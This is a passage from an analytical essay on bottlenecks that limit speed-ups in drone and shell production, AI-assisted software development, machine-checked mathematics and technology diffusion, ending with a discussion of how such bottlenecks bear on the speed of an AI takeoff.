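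The United States tried to move at a similar pace with Replicator, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. The programme was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous air and sea systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 the armed forces had received hundreds of them.

Replicator got hundreds of new systems into service within two years, which is fairly quick for a military purchase, and it showed that senior officials could speed up funding. But much of the programme was central orders for systems already in development, some of them far more expensive than an FPV drone. The forces also had to get systems from different companies to work together. And because China was not jamming the drones, ship commanders in the Pacific could not report failures against its jamming and expect a better drone the next month.

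The Pentagon moved the work to a new office in 2025 and started another programme, Drone Dominance, which is closer to the Ukrainian model. Military operators fly competing companies' small drones, and the results help determine who gets orders. The orders come in several rounds, with rising quantities and falling prices. Frequent small orders give manufacturers a reason to keep improving their drones, but tests on a range are still much less informative than use against an enemy who changes tactics every few weeks.

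Armies at peace can adopt much of the Ukrainian system, such as budgets for individual units, direct contact with manufacturers and lighter approval for cheap drones. They can also buy Ukrainian designs or test their own drones in Ukraine. But they can't easily reproduce the steady demand. Ukraine uses its drones within weeks of delivery, whereas an army at peace would have to store them, and within a year new jammers may make them useless. It makes more sense to buy modest numbers regularly, keep the engineers employed and stockpile motors, magnets and batteries, which go out of date more slowly than finished drones.

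Shells need nearly the opposite policy. They keep for decades if stored properly, so a government can buy them steadily in peacetime and keep the factories working. But it is hard to know which weapons the next war will require. Reim told an audience of soldiers and arms companies in October 2025 that the Army had "gotten it wrong 100 percent of the time". He estimated that about 95% of the new money for ammunition had gone to 155 mm shells, while small attack drones were everywhere on the Ukrainian front. He wants plants that can switch between calibres with new software and minor tooling changes. The factory at Mesquite is the Army's showpiece for that approach.

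## Software written with AI: review, release and finding users

Software needs no factory or imported materials, and most of it needs no regulator's approval. A company can copy a program for almost nothing and deliver it over the internet. Programmers were also among the first to adopt AI on a large scale. If speeding up one step were enough to speed up a whole process, it should have happened in software. AI's effects are also unusually easy to measure there, because programmers' tools record the date of nearly every step.

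### From a line of code to a release

Suppose a programmer wants to let users of a calendar app share an event. The programmer writes new code in several files and saves related changes together, with a short description, as a *commit*. When the feature seems ready, the programmer opens a *pull request* to ask colleagues to check the changes before they are added to the main version. In this *code review*, a colleague reads the code and either asks for corrections or approves it. From time to time, the team packages the project as a *release*, a numbered version for users.

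Writing and testing code takes up about 25–35% of software development time, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). The rest goes on review, working out what users need, debugging, meetings and documentation. Even if writing and testing code took no time, development would be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

### Three generations of tools

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They compared three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which became widely available in 2022, suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents such as Claude Code, from early 2025, edit several files and run tests while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents, from May 2025, work on a task alone and return a finished pull request.

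In this matched event study, the researchers paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similar one who had been active on the same date a year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. They compared the two week by week, from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after, measuring each developer against his or her own earlier average. The table gives the effects in weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimenting.

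| Weekly increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The paper's headline figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases are the rounded sums. The autocomplete figures come from developers in 2022 and the others from 2025, so no single group showed the whole gain. The percentage gain in releases was about a sixth of the gain in commits. The increase in lines of code is less informative, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job.

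All these figures measure throughput, not lead time. The averages overstate the growth in total output, because the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce 11% more.

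The release figure is the least certain. It counts how many of a developer's recent projects published a release in a given week, and it excludes most developers, who had published no releases in the weeks before adoption. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, but the effects for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were indistinguishable from zero.

### Did the tools cause the gains?

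Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To see how much this could bias their estimates, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, but adopters of Docker, a program for packaging software, made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if timing explained all of that 23%, the 109% gain for interactive agents would remain large. A bias of that size could, however, account for the entire 20% gain in releases. The researchers report much smaller effects for the two non-AI products at every step, which makes that explanation less likely.

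Experiments avoid the problem by assigning the tool at random. Earlier field experiments found that autocomplete raised productivity by about 26%, less than the 36% here. A randomised trial of experienced developers found that AI tools made them 19% slower, but it tested tools from early 2025. The gains from Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The increase came among people who had used the tool from the start, so it probably reflects the better model more than practice.

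The study also covers only public projects. GitHub's internal records for November 2025 show that the study included about a quarter of the people using autonomous agents, though it captured 73% of those people's use. Developers who work only on private company code may have had different results.

### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how strongly the later steps hold back the earlier ones. They applied the economists' production function to each step in turn. If the previous step delivers A times as much as before, and people put the same effort into the next step, the output of that next step rises by a factor of

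G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how much the step depends on what it receives. At 0.75, receiving 1% more raises its output by about 0.75% at first. σ is the elasticity of substitution between the code coming in and the human effort at that step.

The researchers used only the autocomplete results because autocomplete helps only with writing code. They started with the 228% increase in lines of code (A = 3.28) and applied the formula five times to get from lines to releases. The values that best matched the measured gains were θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. With these values, the model gives increases of 55% in files and 9% in releases, compared with measured gains of 51% and 10%.

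An elasticity of 0.25 keeps the maximum gain in output small. As A grows without limit, G approaches (1 − θ)^(1/ρ). With two equal inputs, θ is 0.5 and output can rise to at most 1.26 times its original level. With the fitted θ of 0.75, the maximum for a single step is 1.59 times. But new code has to pass through five steps before release, and each step reduces the gain. By the same formula, writing code infinitely fast would raise releases by only 9.4%, and autocomplete had already achieved nearly all of that increase.

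Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice this ceiling. If the model is roughly right, they must have helped with more than writing code, and they do also work across files, summarise changes and point out what a reviewer needs to know. Autonomous agents open pull requests themselves, and their effect on pull requests is much larger than the model predicts. A tool that makes a late step slightly easier can therefore raise releases more than one that makes the first step much faster.

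The figure of 0.25 is quite uncertain because it comes from fitting two numbers to five averages from 2022 and assumes that every step has the same elasticity. The researchers call their production function "highly stylized". *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a blog post named after the paper, objects that software development is not a "linear conveyor belt" and that a single commit often changes fifty files. Its author still finds the chain useful for showing where people have to check and coordinate the work.

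The ceiling would also be higher if people moved to the bottleneck. For two equal inputs, it would double to 2.5 if developers could spend all their former coding time on the other half of the work. *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, an interactive model of researchers who write code, allows for such shifts. It estimates their overall gain at about 2.8 times when they produce eight times as much code. The elasticity hardly changes this estimate because when coding and other work are strong complements, people spend less time coding. An eightfold rise in code then implies that each hour of coding has become more than eight times as productive, which roughly offsets the stronger bottleneck.

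Individual developers can shift their time between tasks quite freely, but a company can shift its employees' time only if the people who used to write code can review their colleagues' work.

### Inside hundreds of companies

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied whole companies, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data link code to tasks, or "issues", in Jira, a program in which teams list their work. An issue counts as resolved once the finished code is in use.

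The companies adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared changes at companies that had adopted AI with changes over the same period at companies that had not yet adopted it. This method, a staggered difference-in-differences design, works if the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI. That may not hold exactly, for instance if well-run companies both adopt AI sooner and improve faster.

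The paper has gone through several versions. The November version covers 655 companies and 720,542 engineers, and the August 2026 version covers 718 companies. All the November results in the table come from *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), by Chris Woodruff, who writes a newsletter on software. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), from the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same November sample. The August figures for review time and comments come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated. The paper's abstract confirms that both rose.

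| After companies adopted AI agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Review time | +49% | +56%, from opening to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The August estimate of the agents' effect on resolved issues was slightly positive, and the data are consistent with a gain of up to 12%. Chen and Stratton also checked whether teams were taking on bigger tasks, which a simple count would miss. They predicted how long an engineer would need for each issue and found no change in the average. Adoption did not noticeably change employment either, and they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a company's total staff.

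The November version is more favourable to AI, although about two thirds of the extra code still didn't show up as finished work. Better agents could explain the improvement, since the data run five months longer. But the set of companies also changed, so comparing the two versions can't show whether better agents were the cause.

The code gains are much smaller than those on GitHub. Chen and Stratton suggest this is because they count a company as an adopter even if many of its engineers rarely use the tools.

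The rise in resolved issues is again a gain in throughput. Review has become slower, and it is unclear whether faster coding offsets this in the total time from idea to release. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports no measurable organisation-level improvement in lead time, how often new code is deployed or how often changes fail.

### Poor drafts or too few reviewers?

Review could take longer because the AI's drafts are worse or because too few people are available to check them. Extra reviewers would shorten a queue but wouldn't improve the drafts.

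Pipeline Mag blames the drafts and concludes that reviewers are not simply reading more. Citing the August version, it reports that reviewers now request changes to about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%, while the average pull request is no larger. That doesn't establish the conclusion, because companies also opened 23% more pull requests. The share of workers doing reviews rose by only 14%, so each reviewer had about 8% more pull requests to read.

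The extra corrections can't explain the whole delay either. If every rejected pull request is resubmitted once, the average number of reviews per pull request rises from 1.13 to 1.25, or by 11%, but review time rose by 49%. Most of the added time must therefore come from longer waits or slower reading.

In Woodruff's figures from the November version, a pull request waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, which suggests a shortage of reviewers. The review itself then took 58.5% longer, which suggests worse drafts or more careful reading. Companies had moved people from coding to review, cutting coding labour by an estimated 22.7% and increasing review labour by an estimated 43.4%. This didn't prevent the delays, probably because reviewers are hard to replace. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew that part of the code. A company can hire another programmer in a few months, but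 the new hire then has to learn how the system works.

Poor drafts also cause longer delays when reviewers are scarce. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer, interviewed by Chen and Stratton, who worked on a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes. That colleague looked at the engineer's work about once a week. On such a team, a mistake that takes ten minutes to correct delays the feature by a week. The same mistake would cause little delay if a reviewer were available every hour, and a correct draft would avoid the second wait entirely.

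The same engineer said the company had begun requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Rules like this lengthen the queue even if the code has since improved. They may also make reviewers stricter, so a higher rejection rate doesn't prove that the drafts are worse. A shortage of qualified reviewers probably causes more of the delay than poor drafts do, but nobody has measured the two separately.

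The additional checking seems to have protected quality. Woodruff had written that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without proper review, and that their software breaks more often. He withdrew both claims after reading the November version, which found no significant change in bug reports per developer. He still cautions that companies that pay for software to analyse their engineering are probably better organised than most, and that the number of bug reports is a poor measure of serious outages.

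### When AI does the reviewing

AI can also review code. By March 2026 nearly 80% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's data had used AI review tools, according to Pipeline Mag. But these tools had commented on only 10.8% of pull requests, so the study's results mostly describe companies where AI writes much of the code and people still check it.

Jellyfish's *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents* reports that these tools took part in 22% of reviews at the average company using them, though a few companies used them for more than half and one reached 92%. Of the AI reviews, 56% got a response from a person and only 18% led to a change in the code. These figures are hard to judge without the same figures for human reviewers, since a review of good code should not lead to changes. But they suggest that most companies were still using AI as an extra commenter rather than as a replacement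 for the person who approves the code.

Chen and Stratton's November version estimates the effect of faster review on software output. According to Woodruff, output in their model rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays as slow as it is now. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4% by 2031, to 2.8 times its level with slow review. These simulations extend recent trends for five years, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

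Woodruff worries that the larger number will tempt managers to weaken review. A company can speed up review without weakening it by using smaller changes, better tests and tools that help people understand the code. It can also shorten approval times by letting one AI model approve another's work, or by setting a target for how quickly teams approve changes. A manager who looks only at average approval times can't tell these approaches apart, and the difference may become visible only when something breaks months later. Automatic approval is probably already worth the risk for a page that displays the office lunch menu, but a bank would need much better evidence before allowing it for its payment system.

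AI has also changed since the researchers collected their data. The GitHub study follows people who adopted agents in 2025, and the data in the August version of the company study end in March 2026, before the current generation of agents. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of the later steps. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* still gave their May figures in September, but Pipeline Mag says the paper now covers more than 500,000 developers and puts the gains from autonomous agents at 240% for commits, 80% for projects and 30% for releases. If that is right, developers are writing even more code and starting more projects, but the gain in releases has not grown.

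### More apps, no more users

Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four online stores. Because a release has little value if nobody uses it, they also measured, for three of the stores, how much people used each month's new products in their first three months.

| Store | New products per month before | New products per month in spring 2026 | Use of each month's new products |
|---|---|---|---|
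| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | roughly stable |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025, after a long decline) | about 60,000 | roughly stable |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | falling, as it was before |
| SourceForge | no acceleration | no acceleration | not measured |

Here, "use" means the number of ratings in Apple's store and the number of downloads in Google's two stores. Both are rough measures, because someone may download an app and never open it, or use one every day without rating it.

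The number of new apps thus grew while their total use stayed about the same, and a larger share of them went almost unused. In Apple's store, the proportion of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. In the Chrome store, the proportion with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Chinese carmakers have a similar problem, with a record number of new models competing for fewer buyers.

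Demirer and colleagues consider whether the new apps might still benefit people by suiting them better. Someone who switches from a general diet app to one for diabetics may be much better off even if they use apps no more than before. The researchers rule out such benefits because a growing share of new apps fails to find even a small audience. That conclusion seems too strong. If the number of new iPhone apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps reach ten ratings. Some of their users may well have found something better, and this would not show up in total ratings.

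The poor results could mean that the additional apps are worse. Developers have less reason to check whether anyone wants an app when it takes a weekend to write instead of six months, so many people will publish one without checking. Testing, polishing and adapting an app to what users want still take time, and a developer who has moved on to the next project may not do them.

The figures could look the same if users are just slow to find good apps. People find apps through search rankings, recommendations and friends, and a store's first page of results has no more room than before. A good app from an unknown developer may need more than three months to find an audience. The researchers' data on agent-built apps cover barely a year, so late successes may be missing.

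The data don't show whether the share of apps with almost no users is growing because new apps are worse or because people can't find them, since either problem leaves an app with few downloads. A store could test this by showing a random selection of new apps to more people. If those apps then kept as many of their users as older apps do, discovery would be the main problem. Without such a test, lower average quality seems the safer guess for most of the additional apps, because developers have one less reason to hold back a weak app when coding it takes little effort. Discovery probably holds back a smaller number of good ones.

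Neither explanation necessarily applies to software that companies write for their own staff or sell directly to other businesses. Such software doesn't appear in these stores, and a company that orders a program for its warehouse already has people to use it.

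## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The cases involve very different products, but in most of them at least one step became much faster. The first table lists gains in lead time and throughput separately, because several programmes achieved one without the other.

| Case | Step that got faster | Gain in lead time | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships and bombers, 1940–1945 | Building a Liberty ship after keel laying, 5.6 times | First Liberty ship within a year; no comparable gain for new aircraft types | More than 7 times as many aircraft a year |
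| Cars, 1980s to 2026 | Engineering, about 2 times in Japan in the 1990s | About 2.5 times, from 60 months to 24 | Record number of new models |
| T-7A trainer | Design up to first flight, perhaps 2 times | About 1.2 times | None so far |
| Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine | Every step, 8 to 25 times | 11 times to emergency use, 5 times to a full licence | From nothing to mass supply within months |
| AI-designed drugs | Discovery, about 3 times | About 1.3 times, if rentosertib succeeds | No undisputed approval yet |
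| Shells | Some production steps | None needed, since the design is old | 2.6 times in four years |
| Drones | Nearly every step | Altered versions in days or weeks | Hundreds of times in three years |
| Software | Coding, 2.8 times as many commits | No measured gain | 1.3 times as many releases |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The lead-time gains for the T-7A and rentosertib depend on Amdahl's law and an assumed duration for the slower alternative, so they can't count as evidence for the law. The car and vaccine figures compare different projects in different years. Software is the only case in which researchers measured both the faster step and the later steps in the same projects.

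Even so, overall gains were generally large where nearly every step changed and small where only an early step did. The cases differ more in which bottleneck came next and how easily anyone could remove it.

| Case | Next limit | What eased it | What that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships and bombers | Slipways, tools, workers, design changes | Prefabrication, state-funded plants, modification centres | Almost $45 billion for aircraft, fewer civilian goods, some cracked hulls |
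| Cars | Durability tests, then buyers | Simulation, shorter tests, exports | Less knowledge of faults before sale |
| T-7A trainer | Flight tests, spare parts, contract terms | More test aircraft, production before tests end | Possible rework on the first aircraft |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Materials and doses | Advance payment, priority orders | About $13 billion by the end of 2020, longer waits abroad |
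| AI-designed drugs | Clinical trials | Skipping a trial phase, faster reviews | Less evidence on doses, less time for other drugs |
| Shells | Shell bodies, propellant, explosives | New plants, an older type of charge | $469 million for a Texas plant with no usable output by March 2026 |
| Drones | Chinese parts, then money | Simpler approval, local parts, allied funding | Incompatible equipment, many failures |
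| Software | Code review, then users | Moving programmers to review | Less time for coding |

### Ways of easing a limit

Running steps side by side depended least on an emergency, and Japanese carmakers did it routinely in the 1980s. It suits organisational bottlenecks, where one group waits for another to finish. Its cost depends on how likely the early work is to be wasted. An engineer who starts a die from a nearly final drawing of a door will usually cut the right shape. A vaccine company that starts mass production before its trials end takes a much larger risk, since most vaccine candidates fail. Companies therefore pay for the overlap themselves when they are fairly sure of the result, and otherwise want outside funding.

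Dropping or weakening a step saves time in testing and approval. An army can do this even in peacetime with drones that are cheap to replace. Faulty ships and vaccines could kill people, but the emergency made that risk acceptable because people were also dying during the wait. Chinese carmakers shortened their tests without any emergency, but such savings last only while the authorities tolerate them, and regulators have now proposed requiring more testing.

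Advance payment eases limits on production and supply. It requires a payer who can afford to lose the money, and governments are seldom willing to take that risk outside an emergency. But money that arrives once an emergency has begun often comes too late, because new machines and factories take a long time to build. Some of the most useful payments in these cases came earlier, such as the British and French aircraft orders of 1939 and 1940, the funding for research on coronavirus spike proteins, and the pre-war orders that kept the Patriot missile production line open.

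Freezing the design helps a factory that has to prepare special tools. It requires users whose needs stay the same, but not an emergency. The buyers of a cargo ship could accept a frozen design, but bomber crews could not, and Ukrainian drone makers would lose most of their drones to jamming if they tried it. A frozen design alone also doesn't make output grow quickly. The 155 mm shell has hardly changed in decades, and American output still grew slowly.

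Making an input at home was the slowest remedy. The new American plants for TNT and nitrocellulose will probably help more in the next war than in this one. Designing around the scarce input is quicker if an older substitute exists. Liberty ships used piston engines, which left the turbines for the Navy. The Army's older propelling charge worked less well because it soon caused a shortage of a different propellant.

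Guaranteeing a buyer removes a limit on demand and makes companies willing to invest. Any government can do this in peacetime by signing long contracts, though few do. The method works where one customer buys most of the output, as with artillery shells and pandemic vaccines, but not for a new phone app, because nobody can guarantee that people will use it.

None of these methods sped up a natural process. Moderna had to follow its volunteers for about two months after their second injection, and rentosertib's patients will take the drug for a year. Authorities can accept a shorter wait, but they then have less evidence to judge by.

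Emergencies also sped up some programmes by putting them ahead of others. American vaccine plants got materials sooner partly at the expense of a factory in India, and wartime shipyards competed with other arms makers for steel. The speed of a favoured programme is therefore a poor guide to how fast a whole economy could go if every industry tried to speed up at once.

### When a computer does the checking

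Checking remained slow in most of these cases, whether it meant flying a jet, treating patients or reading code. Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest exception. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Few used to, because it took far longer than writing an ordinary proof, but AI can now write the Lean version as well.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any earlier year was four, so the annual rate was about 16 times the previous record.

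The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it in November with the company's Claude models. The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. According to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day. A person still has to check that the formal statement of a theorem means what mathematicians intend, but that statement is usually tiny compared with the proof.

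Much new mathematics still arrives without such a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a Lean version "could have issues". For results without a Lean version, progress still depends on how fast people can read the proofs, perhaps with AI's help.

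Automatic checking has also moved the strain to other human work. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for the 2027 meeting, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC listed 1,665 just after the deadline, even though no author could submit more than five. The committee has 99 members, which makes about 17 papers per member, and each paper normally needs several readers. Other conferences have seen similar growth. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

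A proof checker can't do most of this work, because the committee has to decide which correct results matter. The committee also wants speakers who can answer questions about their own papers. Authors therefore have to submit a 20- to 30-minute talk, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching every talk once would take about 700 hours, but reviewers don't have to watch them. Reviewers may use AI to check correctness and earlier work, but STOC expects them to make the judgements themselves.

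Understanding a correct proof can take longer than checking it. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes receiving an AI proof of a problem the researcher had posed years earlier and failed to solve. Repeated checks by AI found no mistake, but the notation was so hard to follow that the researcher decided it would be easiest to prove the result again without the AI's version.

Practical uses may have to wait for the same reason. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct applications of OpenAI's results. He had no doubt that mathematicians would find some if they came to understand the new ideas, unless people leave that work to AI too. So mathematics does have a bottleneck, but it comes later, and people who use mathematics can rely on a checked theorem in the meantime.

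This solution is hard to copy elsewhere because it relies on a mathematical statement defining completely what its proof must establish. Nobody can define "this ejection seat won't injure the pilot" or "this drug slows scarring of the lungs" that completely and then settle it without measurements. Software lies in between, because a computer can prove that a program meets a precise specification, but not that the specification describes what users need.

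### Factories, industries and countries

A few chosen cases can't establish a general rule, but economists have looked for similar delays in broader data. The best-known historical example of such a delay is the electrification of American factories. In *Bottlenecks* (2024), Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson credit the economist Paul David with first proposing, in 1990, that productivity gains lag well behind major inventions because industries are slow to learn how to use them.

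David's paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, describes factories in which one steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power to each machine. At first many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor, because they could arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. But the old factories still worked, so owners had little reason to rebuild them early. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took some twenty years to reach about half.

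This was an organisational bottleneck, and there was no emergency to force a faster change. Part of the delay may have had simpler causes, since motors and electricity were also getting better and cheaper. With only one such history, it is hard to separate the organisational causes from the technical and economic ones.

Acemoglu and colleagues tested a related idea on 462 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007. If a new product needs better versions of several inputs, an industry should innovate less when some of its suppliers improve quickly and others lag, even if their average progress is the same. The researchers compared each industry's productivity growth over five-year periods with the average and variance of its suppliers' growth, where the variance measures how unevenly the suppliers improved. The researchers gave more weight to suppliers that provided more of the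 industry's inputs.

Doubling the variance in suppliers' productivity growth went with about 0.9 percentage points slower productivity growth in the industry they supplied. This effect is large, since Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023) put average growth at only 1.8% per five-year period in an earlier draft. If half of an industry's inputs come from suppliers whose productivity rose 14% in five years, and half from suppliers whose productivity fell 8%, the average gain is 3%. By the draft's main estimate, that industry would grow about 0.9 points less than one whose suppliers all gained 3%. The draft also found that, for a given average, faster progress among the weakest suppliers went with faster growth in the industry they supplied, while faster progress among the strongest went with slower growth.

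The published study estimates that increasingly uneven progress among suppliers could account for essentially all of the slowdown in American manufacturing productivity between the 1970s and 2007, though this is only an accounting exercise. The same shock might affect an industry and its suppliers together, which could produce the correlation without any bottleneck. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and colleagues used technological trends outside the United States to predict how uneven the suppliers' progress would be. They got very similar results, but still call their findings suggestive.

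Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, are more sceptical. They note that the study's productivity data look very different from other datasets. When they repeated the analysis with better data, which divide the economy into fewer, broader industries, uneven progress among suppliers was "if anything, good for growth". The broader industries may explain some of the difference, because averaging fast and slow suppliers together hides the imbalance. Until somebody has data that are both detailed and reliable, it remains unproven that uneven progress slows growth in the economy as a whole. The study also concerns technical progress in inputs, so even if it is right, it shows only that inputs need one another and provides little evidence about delays from testing or permission.

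The spread of technologies that already work is closer to the last step in a product's lead time. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, collected 5,990 national records of adoption and kept the 1,750, covering 112 technologies, that fit an S-shaped curve well. At the median speed, a technology took 27.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level in a country. That is much longer than the 16 years a typical drug takes to develop. Newer technologies have spread faster, with the fitted time falling from 44 years for a technology first sold in 1743 to about 7 years for one first sold in 2011.

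Small, cheap, simple and standardised technologies spread faster than large, complex and customised ones. So did those that wear out sooner or need no raw material to run. This pattern fits the contrast between drones and shell factories quite well. But Greene and colleagues found no such advantage from small size, light material use or short life among technologies that mainly firms adopt. Armies and hospitals buy more like firms than like households, so the pattern may not hold for them.

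Differences between countries explained surprisingly little of the variation in speed. State capacity explained only 2% of it, and research spending had no significant relationship with speed. No combination of traits explained more than 32%. The researchers had no data on particular policies, contracts or supply problems, where most of the bottlenecks in the individual cases arose. These could account for some of the unexplained variation, but so could many other factors.

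### Which programmes people remember

Greene and colleagues acknowledge that their data over-represent successful technologies, because a product that never reached the market leaves no adoption record. The same bias affects famous crash programmes. People remember the Liberty ships and the Covid-19 vaccines because they worked, so these cases are weak evidence that enough money and urgency will speed up anything.

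Less successful efforts get less attention. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which offered loan and price guarantees to companies that would make fuel from coal and shale. The target was 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Oil prices fell, few plants opened, and the government closed the corporation in 1986. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against swine flu in about ten weeks, but the expected epidemic did not occur. The government stopped the campaign after reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disorder. The vaccination campaign was very fast, but people seldom cite it as a model.

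The choice of cases can also exaggerate bottlenecks. Auditors and journalists wrote so much about the T-7A and the Texas shell plant because both had disappointed, and programmes that run smoothly attract fewer investigations.

Official targets give a rough check on how often crash programmes succeed, since governments set them before they knew the result. The Liberty ship programme far exceeded its target, and Operation Warp Speed produced a vaccine on time but was slower to supply the doses. The US Army's shell programme, Replicator and the response to the Bundibugyo outbreak all fell well short of theirs. The sample is small and uneven, and some of the targets were probably unrealistic, but crash programmes look less successful here than in a list of the famous ones. A proper estimate would need a list of programmes drawn up when they began, including those that governments later abandoned.

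## What the bottlenecks imply for the speed of an AI takeoff

People who expect AI to change the economy gradually usually argue roughly as follows:

1. AI speeds up some tasks far more than others.
2. Products, and the economy as a whole, need the slow tasks as well as the fast ones.
3. The slow tasks will stay slow for a long time.
4. So AI's effect on the economy and the physical world will grow gradually, even if AI itself improves quickly.

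Because of these bottlenecks, the argument goes, a fast takeoff in AI capabilities would lead to a slow takeoff in AI's impact. The cases from ships to software support this well, but in all of them people did most of the work. It is less clear that the argument holds once AI can also do most of the slow tasks.

### A project that makes its own inputs

The dispute over takeoff speed is older than modern AI. In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everybody else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and comments.

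Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that help improve one another, and it keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because good tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

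Two weeks later Hanson republished parts of his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". Autarky means self-sufficiency, and he thought futurists expected far more of it than was likely. They pictured space colonies, factories and AI projects that hardly needed the rest of the world, although modern wealth depends on a worldwide division of labour. He wrote that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but that small groups that trade are too, and remain far ahead.

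Yudkowsky answered that a project can stop depending on its suppliers by making its own inputs. Engelbart had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a utility. He couldn't improve either, so his better software did little to speed up the next round of improvements. Yudkowsky contrasted this with molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom, including solar cells and copies of themselves. A group that owned such machines could compound its gains without waiting for anyone else.

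Yudkowsky conceded that self-sufficiency would probably come gradually. A factory might make 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside. If many countries were racing, none would suddenly become the only one with self-copying machines.

Partial self-sufficiency postpones the limit that the last 1% places on growth, but doesn't remove it. If the factory starts out using a hundredth of the world's supply of that chip, it can grow a hundredfold by outbidding other buyers before it has to wait for more chip plants.

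Hanson also pointed out that fully automated plants needn't be self-sufficient, since they could specialise and send one another parts. Yudkowsky replied that computers do nearly all their own processing, although specialised machines elsewhere could do some of it faster. But information costs almost nothing to send, and a computer can process it without mining anything.

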